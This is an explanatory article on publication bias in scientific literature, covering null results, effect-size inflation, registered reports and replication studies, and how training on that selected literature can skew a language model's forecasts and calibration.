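# Publication bias in scientific training data and its effect on what language models expect

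## Publication bias, effect sizes and what it means for a model to hold a prior

Publication bias occurs when a study's chance of publication depends on its result. Journals, and researchers choosing what to submit, favour positive, new or striking findings, so a field's published record differs from the research actually done. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get much of their scientific information from that record.

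Suppose two teams run careful trials of the same new antidepressant. Each randomly assigns 100 patients to the drug and 100 to a placebo, then scores everyone on the same depression scale. The drug's true benefit is 2 points, but by chance one team estimates 2.8 points and the other 1.2. Only the 2.8-point result passes the usual statistical test, so it appears in a journal and the other goes unpublished. Anyone who saw both trials could average them and get the correct figure of 2 points. If a language model's training text contains only the published trial, it includes the 2.8-point estimate and no sign that another trial took place.

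The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the problem of unpublished null results in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (1979). He described an extreme case in which every effect that researchers test is really zero, journals publish the 5% of studies that came out positive by chance, and the other 95% stay in file drawers. Because nobody can count the unpublished studies, he proposed calculating how many unseen null results it would take to overturn a published conclusion, then judging whether that many could plausibly exist. In medicine, at least, researchers never submitted most of the missing studies, and journals rejected only a small share. Investigators who didn't submit a study mostly explain that the result did not interest them.

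### Significance, power and effect size

The "usual statistical test" yields a p-value. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's position on the subject, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified set of assumptions, of data at least as extreme as the data observed. For the antidepressant, the key assumption is the null hypothesis that the drug does nothing. If patients' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the published trial has a p-value of about 0.014. This means that if the drug did nothing, about 14 of every 1,000 such trials would show a gap of 2.8 points or more in either direction. The unpublished trial has a p-value of 0.29. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less.

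A null result is one that does not show the effect the study looked for. It does not by itself prove that the effect is absent. The drug in the unpublished trial works, for example, but the trial's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true benefits compatible with its data, runs from about −1.0 to 3.4 points. That range includes zero, the true benefit and the other team's estimate. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against reading a large p-value as support for the null hypothesis, because many other hypotheses may fit the data equally well or better. This advice is hard to follow. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that people who see confidence intervals make fewer flat statements that an effect is present or absent, though many still overstate how certain the interval is. The wording matters for anything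 that learns from text, because an author can describe the same data as "the drug had no effect" or "the trial was too small to tell," which mean very different things.

Nor does a p-value measure how large an effect is. A trivial benefit becomes significant if the trial is big enough. For size, researchers use an effect size, often Cohen's d:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation within the groups

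The antidepressant's true d is 2/8, or 0.25. The published trial estimated 0.35 and the unpublished one 0.15. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) explains that dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. A d of 0.2 is usually labelled small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens calls these cut-offs arbitrary and points out that an intervention with a d of 0.1 would have large consequences if it reliably reduced suicides. If scores follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.25 means that a randomly chosen patient on the drug will have done better than a randomly chosen patient on placebo about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless drug.

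Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. It depends on the sample size, the size of the effect and the threshold for significance. With 100 patients per group and a true d of 0.25, power is about 42%. If a hundred teams ran this trial faithfully, around 58 would get a null result even though the drug works. Lakens gives 80% as the generally accepted minimum, which here would take about 250 patients per group. That minimum is a value judgement. Combined with a 5% threshold, it implies that a false alarm is four times as serious as a miss, and some researchers think misses can be more harmful than this ratio suggests.

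### Selection inside a paper

Publication bias affects whole studies, but published papers can also omit results. In selective outcome reporting, a trial might measure depression, anxiety, sleep and quality of life, but its authors report only the outcome that improved. Litigation over Pfizer's marketing of the drug gabapentin revealed that published trial reports had introduced new primary outcomes, omitted some that the protocols had defined, and given prominence to favourable secondary outcomes.

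In p-hacking, researchers try one analysis after another until something is significant. They might drop the outliers, split the patients by sex, or adjust for age. If a drug has no effect and researchers run five independent tests, the chance that at least one reaches p ≤ 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With twenty tests it is 64%. Wasserstein and Lazar say that reporting only the significant analyses makes the p-values "essentially uninterpretable". They add that choosing what to present after seeing the results causes the same problem, even without many formal tests.

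Like the file drawer, these practices leave too many significant results in the literature, but they need a different remedy. Publishing the missing antidepressant trial would correct the average, but it would not fix a paper that reported only one of the twenty analyses tried.

### Replications, registered reports and retractions

A replication study repeats an earlier study to see whether its finding recurs. Low power makes a failed replication hard to interpret. A third team that repeated the published antidepressant trial at the same size would have only a 42% chance of a significant result, so a failure would be weak evidence against the drug. Larger replications provide stronger evidence. Failed replications are themselves null results, so they may also go unpublished.

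Registered reports attack the problem at its source by moving the journal's decision to a point before anyone knows the result. The process has two stages of review:

- At Stage 1 the researchers submit their question, design, sampling plan and analysis plan before they collect data. The journal can reject the plan, ask for changes or accept it in principle, which commits it to publishing the study whichever way it comes out.
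- At Stage 2 reviewers check whether the researchers followed the plan and disclosed any departures from it, and whether the data support the conclusions. A null result is not a ground for rejection.

The journal *Cortex* introduced the modern format in 2013. *Nature* adopted it in 2023 and extended it to more fields in 2026. If both antidepressant teams had used this format, both trials would be in print. The plan also limits p-hacking, since reviewers can compare the paper's analysis with the one the authors promised.

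A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper, usually because of serious error or misconduct. Journals don't normally retract a paper because its findings failed to replicate, so such findings mostly stay in the literature unmarked. When a journal does retract a paper, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### Where science enters a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its developer first collects a training corpus, the text the model will learn from, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The developer repeats this over trillions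 of tokens. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true or whether a study that contradicts it went unpublished.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, this meant training on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then with rewards for good answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process and the data, so readers can see where scientific text enters. Of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the pretraining mix, 76.1% came from web pages, 13.6% from PDFs crawled from academic sites and paper repositories, 0.86% from papers in LaTeX (the typesetting language of mathematics and physics), and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks.

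The 13.6% includes many kinds of PDFs besides journal articles. The crawl collected 238 million PDFs, which filters cut to 108 million. The crawler did not bypass paywalls, so an article from a subscription journal could enter only if a free copy existed. Its abstract is often free to read, though, and authors use the abstract to present the finding they most want readers to notice. The filters also removed documents that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. These limits exclude supplements that consist mostly of results tables but not articles in ordinary prose.

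Much science reaches the corpus second-hand, through web pages. A positive trial may produce an abstract page, a university press release, several news stories and a paragraph in a review article. An unpublished trial produces none of these. Ettinger and colleagues cut their web pages from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates, but this removes copies and repeated passages. A newspaper's own account of a trial stays in the corpus because it is new text.

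*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an 8-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, also includes research publications among its 30 sources. The companies behind the leading closed models give less detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists academic and research repositories among the most relevant domains its crawler visited, and mentions text generated by earlier OpenAI models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists web documents from the research sector and private datasets on scientific reasoning.

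Outsiders can't tell how much of the journal literature that amounts to. European rules call for more disclosure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a template in which large providers list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. But AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a review of these disclosures by a research group in Dublin, found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls.

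### A prior, and how to ask for one

In statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities someone assigns to the possible answers before seeing the data. A model-held prior is a set of such probabilities obtained from a language model. Suppose we describe the antidepressant trial to a model, with 100 patients on the drug, 100 on placebo and no results yet. We ask for the probability that the drug beats placebo with a p-value of 0.05 or less, and for the expected size of the benefit. The model's answers might be 70% and 2.8 points, give or take 0.8 (these figures are invented). Someone who knew the true benefit would have answered 42% and 2 points.

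One wrong forecast is weak evidence that a model is poorly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the trials it gives a 70% chance of success should succeed. Calibration also depends on what is being forecast, because the probability that a published paper reports a benefit differs from the probability that the drug has one.

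A prior still affects estimates after data arrive. Suppose a new trial of the same size finds a benefit of 1.2 points. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior with evidence, a forecaster who started from 2.8 points, give or take 0.8, should now estimate about 2.3. One who started from 2.0 with the same uncertainty should estimate about 1.7, so the two still disagree by more than half a point after reading the same trial.

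A model "holds" a prior only in a figurative sense. Its parameters determine a probability for the next token given all the text before it, rather than storing a single number for antidepressants. The model produces the 70% only when someone asks a question, and different wording can produce a different answer. For example, if someone asks for the chance that the trial fails, the reply may not be 30%. Researchers therefore need a way to elicit the prior, such as asking for a probability or an interval in several phrasings, because one reply to one prompt is weak evidence of what a model expects in general.

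Several steps separate the file drawer from a forecast like this one. Researchers publish only some of the studies they complete. Developers train a model on those papers and on other writing about them, and the trained model gives probabilities and effect sizes when asked. A skew at one step may not carry over to the next, because the web also has a lot of writing about failed replications and publication bias, and post-training can change how a model answers. Showing that the skew reaches the forecast therefore requires evidence for each step.

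Developers could try to remedy publication bias by adding missing results to the training data, labeling retracted papers, or giving some documents more weight than others. They already weight documents routinely. Ettinger and colleagues had 21.4 billion tokens of LaTeX papers in their pool and trained on 50.8 billion, so they used each token about 2.4 times on average. They set such proportions by training many small models on different mixes and predicting which mix would do best on a set of benchmark tasks. They did not factor in whether a paper's findings had held up.

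## How selective publication removes null results and inflates effect sizes

To measure publication bias directly, researchers need a list of studies drawn up before the results were known. A funding programme can supply one, but journals can't, because they never see most of the missing studies. Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), supported by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults for researchers chosen by competition. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced the 249 studies that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. For 221 of them, the researchers could establish both the result and whether it was published in a journal.

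They called a result strong if the data supported all or most of the study's hypotheses, null if the data supported few or none, and mixed otherwise. They relied on the researchers' own interpretation of the data, since researchers use it to decide whether to write a paper. Of the 91 studies with strong results, 56 (62%) were published in journals, compared with 10 of the 48 (21%) with null results. Null results made up 22% of the studies TESS ran but only 9% of the published ones.

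Researchers never wrote up 31 of the 48 null results, compared with 4 of the 91 strong ones. Journals accepted the papers that were written at similar rates, taking 10 of 17 null papers and 56 of 87 strong ones. Franco and colleagues also had detailed emails from 26 researchers who had abandoned a null result. Fifteen thought no journal would want it, and nine had moved on to other projects. The remaining two had later published papers supporting their original hypotheses using smaller convenience samples, while their null results from nationally representative samples stayed unpublished.

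Equal acceptance rates for null and positive results do not entirely rule out editorial bias. If researchers submit only the null results they think an editor will like, the rates can look equal even though editors are generally less willing to accept null results.

Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, repeated the 2014 study, this time by surveying people who applied to TESS between late 2012 and early 2018. Among the 107 funded studies, 75% of significant results and 46% of non-significant ones had been published. The gap had shrunk from about 41 percentage points to about 29, mainly because the share of non-significant results that researchers did not write up had fallen from 65% to 28%. Journals accepted about four in five submitted papers, whether or not the results were significant. The period overlaps with a broad campaign for more open research practices,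 and the well-known 2014 paper may also have changed how TESS researchers behave.

TESS studies pass peer review before they start and must have adequate statistical power, so they are better than average. Franco and colleagues thought publication bias was unlikely to be milder elsewhere, because people who have won an expensive national sample have more reason to publish whatever they find. The later survey gives some evidence from applicants whom TESS turned down but who ran their studies anyway, mostly on cheaper samples. They published 57% of significant results and 36% of non-significant ones. They published less overall than accepted applicants, but the gap between significant and non-significant results was no wider.

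### Null results in a whole discipline

Survey experiments are a small part of social science. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) examined almost all of recent political science, covering 101,475 articles from 156 journals. Of those articles, 39,820 used statistics. They had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, record what each abstract reported. They first tested it on a sample where experts had settled the right answers, and it missed fewer details than trained graduate students.

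Of the statistical articles, 94% reported at least one non-null result in the abstract, 18% reported at least one null result, and only 1.7% reported null results alone. A null result missing from the abstract may still be in the paper, but the freely available text used to train a model may include only the abstract.

How many null results should there be? Briggs and colleagues built a simple model to find out. They took average power in political science to be 25%, from earlier work, and assumed generously that three quarters of the hypotheses researchers test are true. With the usual 5% threshold, the chance that any one test gives a null result is

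1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80

If a study runs five independent tests, each with an 80% chance of a null result, all five will be null about 33% of the time (0.80⁵). About a third of studies should therefore have no significant results to report, but only about one abstract in fifty reports none. In the model, these two figures are consistent if an all-null study has a 3.8% chance of being published with a null result in its abstract. This chance is relative, because the model sets the equivalent chance for a study with a significant result at 100%. All-null studies are therefore at a disadvantage of about 26 to 1. Under other plausible assumptions, the disadvantage ranges from roughly 10 to 1 to 100 to 1.

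The early TESS figures imply a ratio of only 3 to 1. Much of the difference probably comes from what each method counts. Franco and colleagues knew which studies had null results. Briggs and colleagues infer the null results from assumptions about statistical power, and their ratio includes everything that happens between running a test and publishing an abstract. Suppose a researcher gets five null results, tries a few more analyses, finds one with p below 0.05 and publishes the study as a positive result. Briggs and colleagues say their model cannot separate this case from a study that was never published.

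Recent reforms have barely changed the share of statistical articles whose abstracts report only null results. It was 1.8% in 2010–2014, 1.6% in 2015–2019 and 1.7% in 2020–2024, even though data sharing and preregistration (publicly filing a study plan in advance) became much more common. The share was higher among preregistered articles, at 6.3%, and the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* had the highest of any journal, at 13%.

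### What registered reports show

Journals agree to publish registered reports before anyone has seen the data, so these reports offer another way to estimate what journals would look like without selective publication. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 standard papers. The data supported that hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

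A 96% success rate is implausible by itself. To reach it honestly, psychologists would have to be right about almost every hypothesis and run almost every study with power above 95%. But the 52-point gap does not measure publication bias alone, because researchers choose the format rather than having it assigned at random. Registered reports promise publication regardless of the result, which matters most to researchers who doubt that the result will be positive. Researchers with a safe hypothesis have less reason to accept the extra round of review. The format also suits replications, and researchers often replicate findings they already distrust. Either tendency would lower the success rate of registered reports even if journals had no preference for positive results.

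The samples also differed because Scheel and colleagues found their standard papers by searching for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis", and did not match them to the registered reports by journal or topic. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) paired each of 170 registered reports with two standard papers from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible. Among papers that stated hypotheses, the data fully or partly supported an average of 46% of the hypotheses in registered reports and 78% in standard papers. This gap of 32 percentage points is smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found, but the two are not strictly comparable because O'Mahony counted every hypothesis and not just the first. Even when topics are matched, researchers may still choose registered reports for their riskier questions.

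Poor execution probably doesn't explain why registered reports have fewer positive results. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* describes a study that compared 29 registered reports with 57 matched articles, half of them by the same lead authors, and found signs of higher quality in the registered reports.

Preregistration may not be enough to reduce publication bias unless the journal also commits to publishing the results. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered, and found neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects in the preregistered group. By contrast, Briggs and colleagues found a higher share of null results among preregistered political science studies. In both cases the researchers chose whether to preregister,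 so neither comparison isolates the effect of preregistration.

### How the filter inflates effect sizes

Removing null results also distorts the results that remain. Suppose many teams test a treatment whose true effect is d = 0.2, with 50 people in the treatment group and 50 in the control group. Each team's estimate will differ from 0.2 by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that chance variation, is approximately

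s = √(2/n) = √(2/50) = 0.2

where n is the number of people per group. The estimates follow a normal distribution centred on 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A positive estimate is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 0.39. If journals print only significant results, no team that gets the right answer can publish it. Every positive estimate in print must be at least about twice the truth.

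To find the average of those estimates, first measure how far the threshold lies above the true effect δ, in standard errors:

c = 1.96 − δ/s = 1.96 − 1 = 0.96

The chance of exceeding it is the area under the standard normal curve to the right of 0.96, which is 0.17. This is the study's power. (The chance of a significant result in the wrong direction is about 0.15%, small enough to ignore here.) The mean of a normal distribution above a cut-off has a standard formula:

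mean published estimate = δ + s × φ(c) / [1 − Φ(c)]

Here φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c, and 1 − Φ(c) is the area to the right of c. The mean is 0.2 + 0.2 × (0.252 / 0.169), or about 0.50. The exaggeration ratio, which is the average published estimate divided by the true effect, is about 2.5. This inflation comes entirely from which studies are published, since no team has made a mistake or tried a second analysis.

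Larger studies bring the threshold down, so more of the accurate estimates get through. For the same true effect of 0.2:

| People per group | Smallest significant estimate | Power | Mean published estimate | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.55 | 11% | 0.69 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 17% | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 29% | 0.37 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 52% | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 81% | 0.22 | 1.1 |
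| 800 | 0.10 | 98% | 0.20 | 1.0 |

The antidepressant with a true benefit of 2 points falls in between. Its trials had 42% power, and if a hundred teams each ran one, the trials with significant results would show an average benefit of about 3 points.

Publishing more studies doesn't correct the inflation if only significant positive results are published. If the true effect is 0.2, the average of a thousand published studies with 50 people per group will be very close to 0.50, and will look precise. Worse, it is hard to tell from the published effect sizes which treatments work. At this sample size, significant positive results average 0.47 for a treatment that does nothing, 0.50 for one with a true effect of 0.2, and 0.60 for one with a true effect of 0.5. The treatments differ mainly in how often their studies succeed (2.5%, 17% and 71% of the time), which readers can't see when the failures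 go unpublished.

In practice some null results are published, which reduces the inflation considerably. In the example with 50 people per group, if significant and null results are published at the rates Franco and colleagues found for strong and null ones, 62% and 21%, the average published estimate drops to 0.27, about 1.4 times the true effect. At the later TESS rates it is 0.23, or 1.1 times the true effect. If null results are ten times less likely to be published than significant ones, the ratio is 1.9, and if they are a hundred times less likely, it is 2.4. The exaggeration in a field therefore depends on both its power and its publication probabilities. Statisticians can correct for selective publication by giving under-published results more weight, but only if they have a reasonable estimate of how strong the selection is.

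### What happens when researchers repeat published studies

The calculation predicts that a published effect will shrink when someone repeats the study and reports the result regardless of outcome. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published the best-known test of this prediction. They repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original result 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). A similar project in cancer biology repeated 50 experiments on animals and cells and reproduced fewer than half of the results.

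The largest recent replication effort is SCORE, a programme started in 2019 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026) reports its results. SCORE's replication teams sampled papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018 and tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 of them. Other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance. The replications found a significant result in the same direction for 49% of the papers, a null result for 40%, and a significant result with a different pattern for 10%. Of the individual claims, 55% replicated.

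SCORE measured effect sizes as correlations (r), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications, which for two groups of equal size corresponds to a drop in d from about 0.5 to 0.2. The effect was smaller in the replication than in the original for 80% of papers.

That drop happens to match the worked example, but it probably has several causes. The original papers had a median sample of 206 people, close to the table's row for 100 per group, where the filter would inflate an effect of 0.2 only to about 0.37. P-hacking could explain some of the rest, as could a mixture of true effects, some zero and others well above 0.2. Some replications may also have differed from the originals in ways that weakened the effect. And because SCORE chose only positive claims to repeat, some shrinkage would occur even if journals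 published everything. To estimate how much that choice mattered, the teams recorded every relevant claim in 200 papers, significant or not. Of the 3,066 claims, 89.6% were significant, so the teams had few null claims to pass over, because journals and authors had already done most of the selecting.

The 49% also depends on what counts as success. SCORE applied 13 different yes-or-no measures, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data and asking whether the combined effect was significant, so the original data counted toward the replication's success. The lowest came from asking whether the original effect size fell inside the replication's confidence interval, a test that is hard for an inflated estimate to pass even when the effect is real.

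### Why a failed replication doesn't prove the original false

A replication can miss a real effect by chance, so a 49% success rate does not mean that half of published findings are false. Such misses are more likely than a replication's stated power suggests when the published effect is inflated. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect size. For an original estimate of d = 0.5, that power requires about 170 people per group. If the true effect is d = 0.2, a replication of that size has only about 45% power, so more than half of such replications would fail to reach significance even though the effect exists.

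A replication can also test something slightly different from the original. SCORE gives the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on why the original effect occurred. If the result changes, the original claim may be wrong, it may hold only under conditions that nobody had identified, or the replication may have been carried out incorrectly.

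*A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* links the pessimistic interpretation of replication rates to a simple model in which every claim is either true or null. If effects come in all sizes, many failed replications will involve effects that are real but much smaller than first reported. In those cases, someone who believed a published d of 0.5 would still greatly overestimate the effect.

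A successful replication can also be misleading. If the original study used a flawed measure or overlooked a confounding factor, a faithful replication will probably repeat the flaw and get the same result.

### Differences between fields

SCORE is large enough to compare disciplines, though some of the groups are small. The percentages in this table count a replication as successful if it was significant and showed the original pattern:

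| Discipline | Papers repeated | Successful | Median original r | Median replication r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 43% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 13 | 63% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The differences in success rates between disciplines are small enough to be due to chance. The effect sizes look more uneven. The median fell by about two thirds in political science and about a quarter in education, so a single correction factor for all of social science would probably be wrong for many parts of it. But groups of 13 or 15 papers are too small to support a separate correction for each discipline.

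The contrast between registered reports and traditional articles may be weaker outside psychology. In *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that in sport and exercise science the data supported the first hypothesis in 70% of registered reports and 86% of traditional articles. They found only ten registered reports with hypotheses, so a single paper moves the 70% figure by ten points. When they counted all hypotheses, the rates were 54% for registered reports and 79% for traditional articles.

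Exaggerated results also appear in some fields that don't rely on p-values. Engineers and physicists describe how fluids move with partial differential equations, which computers solve slowly, and many papers propose machine learning as a faster method. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 82 articles that compared the speed of such a method with that of a standard solver on a fluid-related equation. Seventy-six (93%) claimed that machine learning was faster, and four reported that it was slower.

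McGreivy and Hakim then judged that 60 of the 76 comparisons (79%) used a weak baseline. Some authors had timed a rough machine-learning answer against a standard solver set to very high accuracy. Any solver runs faster at lower accuracy, so this method can show a large speed-up even when machine learning has no advantage. Other authors had compared machine learning with an outdated or inefficient solver. The larger speed-ups tended to come from comparisons with weak baselines. When McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the results against stronger baselines, the standard solver beat machine learning in seven. They mostly chose highly cited papers on simpler problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

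A weak baseline, like p-hacking, produces a favourable result within the paper itself. McGreivy and Hakim argue that researchers also leave negative results unreported, but their evidence for this is only indirect because their field has no equivalent of the TESS list.

Žanko and Culina, in *The significance gap* (2026), examined 26,547 estimates from 359 papers in five leading ecology journals. Only 49.7% of the estimates were significant, but 98.9% of the papers contained at least one significant estimate. They conclude that a paper needs one significant finding to get published and can then report null results freely alongside it. The 98.9% is weak support for this because the typical paper reported 30 estimates. By Žanko and Culina's own calculation, if each estimate had an independent 49.7% chance of being significant, 99.0% of papers would contain at least one significant estimate.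 They reply that researchers may run so many analyses because they need one to succeed. Papers with fewer estimates did have a higher share of significant ones, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

Žanko and Culina also looked at 104,418 effects that other researchers had extracted for ecological meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Of these effects, 41.1% were significant, and only 63.6% of the contributing studies had a significant effect among those extracted. Part of the difference between the two collections arises because meta-analysts take a median of two effects per study. When Žanko and Culina drew one effect at random from each study, the gap narrowed to 60% significant among the headline findings and 46% in the meta-analyses. Meta-analysts seem to recover some null results that a reader of the headline findings would miss, but this does not remove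 the bias. In earlier work that Žanko and Culina cite, two thirds of the significant averages from ecological meta-analyses stopped being significant after a correction for publication bias.

In the five ecology journals, significant results were also more common in the main text (60.1% of estimates) than in the supplements (48.5%). Filters like Olmo 3's, which drop table-heavy supplements, would therefore tend to remove the part of a paper where null results are more common.

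## How training on published papers shapes what a model expects

For each token in the corpus, pretraining gives the model a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token. The penalty is 0.11 for a token the model rated at 90% and 2.30 for one it rated at 10%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty, called the cross-entropy loss. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training data. If 66 of every 100 abstracts with a certain opening go on to report a benefit, the model minimizes its loss by giving a benefit a probability of 66%.

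Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong* that this makes a model well calibrated when its training data are representative of the task. Publication bias breaks that condition when forecasting experiments, because the studies in the corpus are not representative of the studies people run.

### The selection formula

Let x be a setting, such as trials of a new antidepressant, and y a possible result. Write p(y | x) for the probability that a study in that setting gets result y, and s(y) for the publication probability of a study with that result. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of results among published studies:

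p(y | x, published) = p(y | x) s(y) / Σ p(y′ | x) s(y′)

The numerator is the chance that a study gets result y and is published. The denominator adds up this chance over every possible result y′, so that the probabilities sum to 1. If s is the same for every result, it cancels, so losing nine in ten studies at random would leave the proportions in the literature correct, apart from chance variation.

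Now suppose researchers run 1,000 studies and s differs between positive and null results:

| Result | Studies run | Publication probability | Studies published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 300 | 0.9 | 270 |
| Null | 700 | 0.2 | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 410 |

Of the 410 published studies, 270 are positive, so a model that matches the published record assigns a 66% probability to a positive result, even though only 30% of all 1,000 studies were positive. The 590 unpublished studies, 560 of them null, left no text to train on, so they can't affect the loss, which is averaged over the tokens in the training data.

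Training would pull a model away from the right answer. If each study's outcome is a single token, a model that correctly predicted 30% positive would receive an average penalty of 0.91 on the published studies, while one that predicted 66% would receive 0.64. Training would therefore move the first model's prediction towards 66%.

The true odds of a positive result are 3 to 7, and a positive study is 4.5 times as likely to be published as a null one, so the odds among published studies are 27 to 14. The publication probabilities affect this result only through their ratio. With the ratio of about 3 to 1 in the early TESS survey experiments, a true positive rate of 30% would become 56% in print. With the ratio of 26 to 1 that Briggs and colleagues inferred for political science studies that found nothing significant, it would become 92%. The formula also applies when y is an effect size,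 and it then gives the inflated averages that come from publishing only significant estimates.

Statisticians can run the calculation backwards. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) corrects for selection by dividing the number of published results of each kind by s, the share of those results that get published. In the example, this gives 270/0.9 = 300 positive results and 140/0.2 = 700 null results. But the published results alone don't give s. A field that ran only 410 studies, got positive results in 66% of them and published them all would have the same counts of positive and null papers.

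### Why the training objective doesn't remove the skew

Language models often prefer correct answers even when their training text contains both correct and incorrect ones, so training might also filter out a bias in the literature. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested when such filtering happens by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the correct solution.

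When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% on the correct solution, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, slightly below 50% because the false solutions were shorter. Models did shift toward the correct solution with one other consistent rule, for reasons Krestnikov could not explain, so consistency does not always prevent that shift. Still, publication bias is closer to the consistent error than to the random one, since it pushes nearly every field in the same direction.

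A further difficulty, which no mathematics corpus can reproduce, is that all 270 positive papers in the example may be entirely accurate. A perfect filter for false sentences would then keep them all, and the model would still learn 66%.

Real models only approach the best fit. The corpus may contain three trials of a given drug, or none, so a model has to generalise from similar studies, and the details in the prompt affect which studies count as similar. Registered reports in psychology, for example, have far fewer positive results than standard papers. A model that has learned this difference should expect fewer positive results when a prompt mentions the format. In the formula, the format is part of x, and s is close to flat for registered reports.

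Post-training further loosens the link to corpus frequencies. Training on example answers still teaches a model to match a distribution of text, but reinforcement learning and preference training make answers more probable if they earn rewards or win comparisons. Xie and colleagues argue that this concentrates probability on favoured answers. They took a four-billion-parameter model that had already undergone reinforcement learning and trained it further on example answers, which cut its average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. They measured confidence on tasks such as trivia and arithmetic, not forecasts of experiments. If the same sharpening applied to forecasts, an assistant could turn a 66% forecast into near-certainty, though rewards for accurate forecasting could equally bring it back towards 30%.

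### Expectations about papers and expectations about the world

An estimate that 66% of studies find an effect can be accurate for published studies but much too high for all the studies that are carried out. If someone hides the last lines of a journal abstract and asks whether the study found an effect, 66% is well calibrated. But if a hospital is about to start a study of the same kind and asks how likely a positive result is, the answer should be 30%.

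Whether a treatment works is a separate question from whether its next trial will be positive. The antidepressant in the earlier example works, but its trials have only 42% power. If journals published positive trials with probability 0.9 and null ones with probability 0.2, about 77% of the published trials would be positive. A model that predicted a 77% chance of a positive result in the next trial would greatly overestimate the true chance of 42%, even though it would be correct that the drug works.

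A test built from published findings has the same publication bias as the training corpus, so a model that has absorbed that bias will look well calibrated on it. Exposing the error requires results that were recorded regardless of outcome, such as those in registered reports, replication projects and complete trial registries.

*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) used simulations to test how well ordinary statistical models, rather than language models, predict a replication's result from earlier published studies. As publication bias grew stronger, the share of uncorrected forecasts that were too high rose from around half to over 70%. Under strong bias, intervals meant to contain the replication result 95% of the time did so less than 85% of the time. Correcting for selective publication removed most of the error. In the most accurate model, the correction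 shifted the intervals but left them almost as narrow as before. Lowering confidence alone would not have fixed the uncorrected forecasts, because they were centred in the wrong place.

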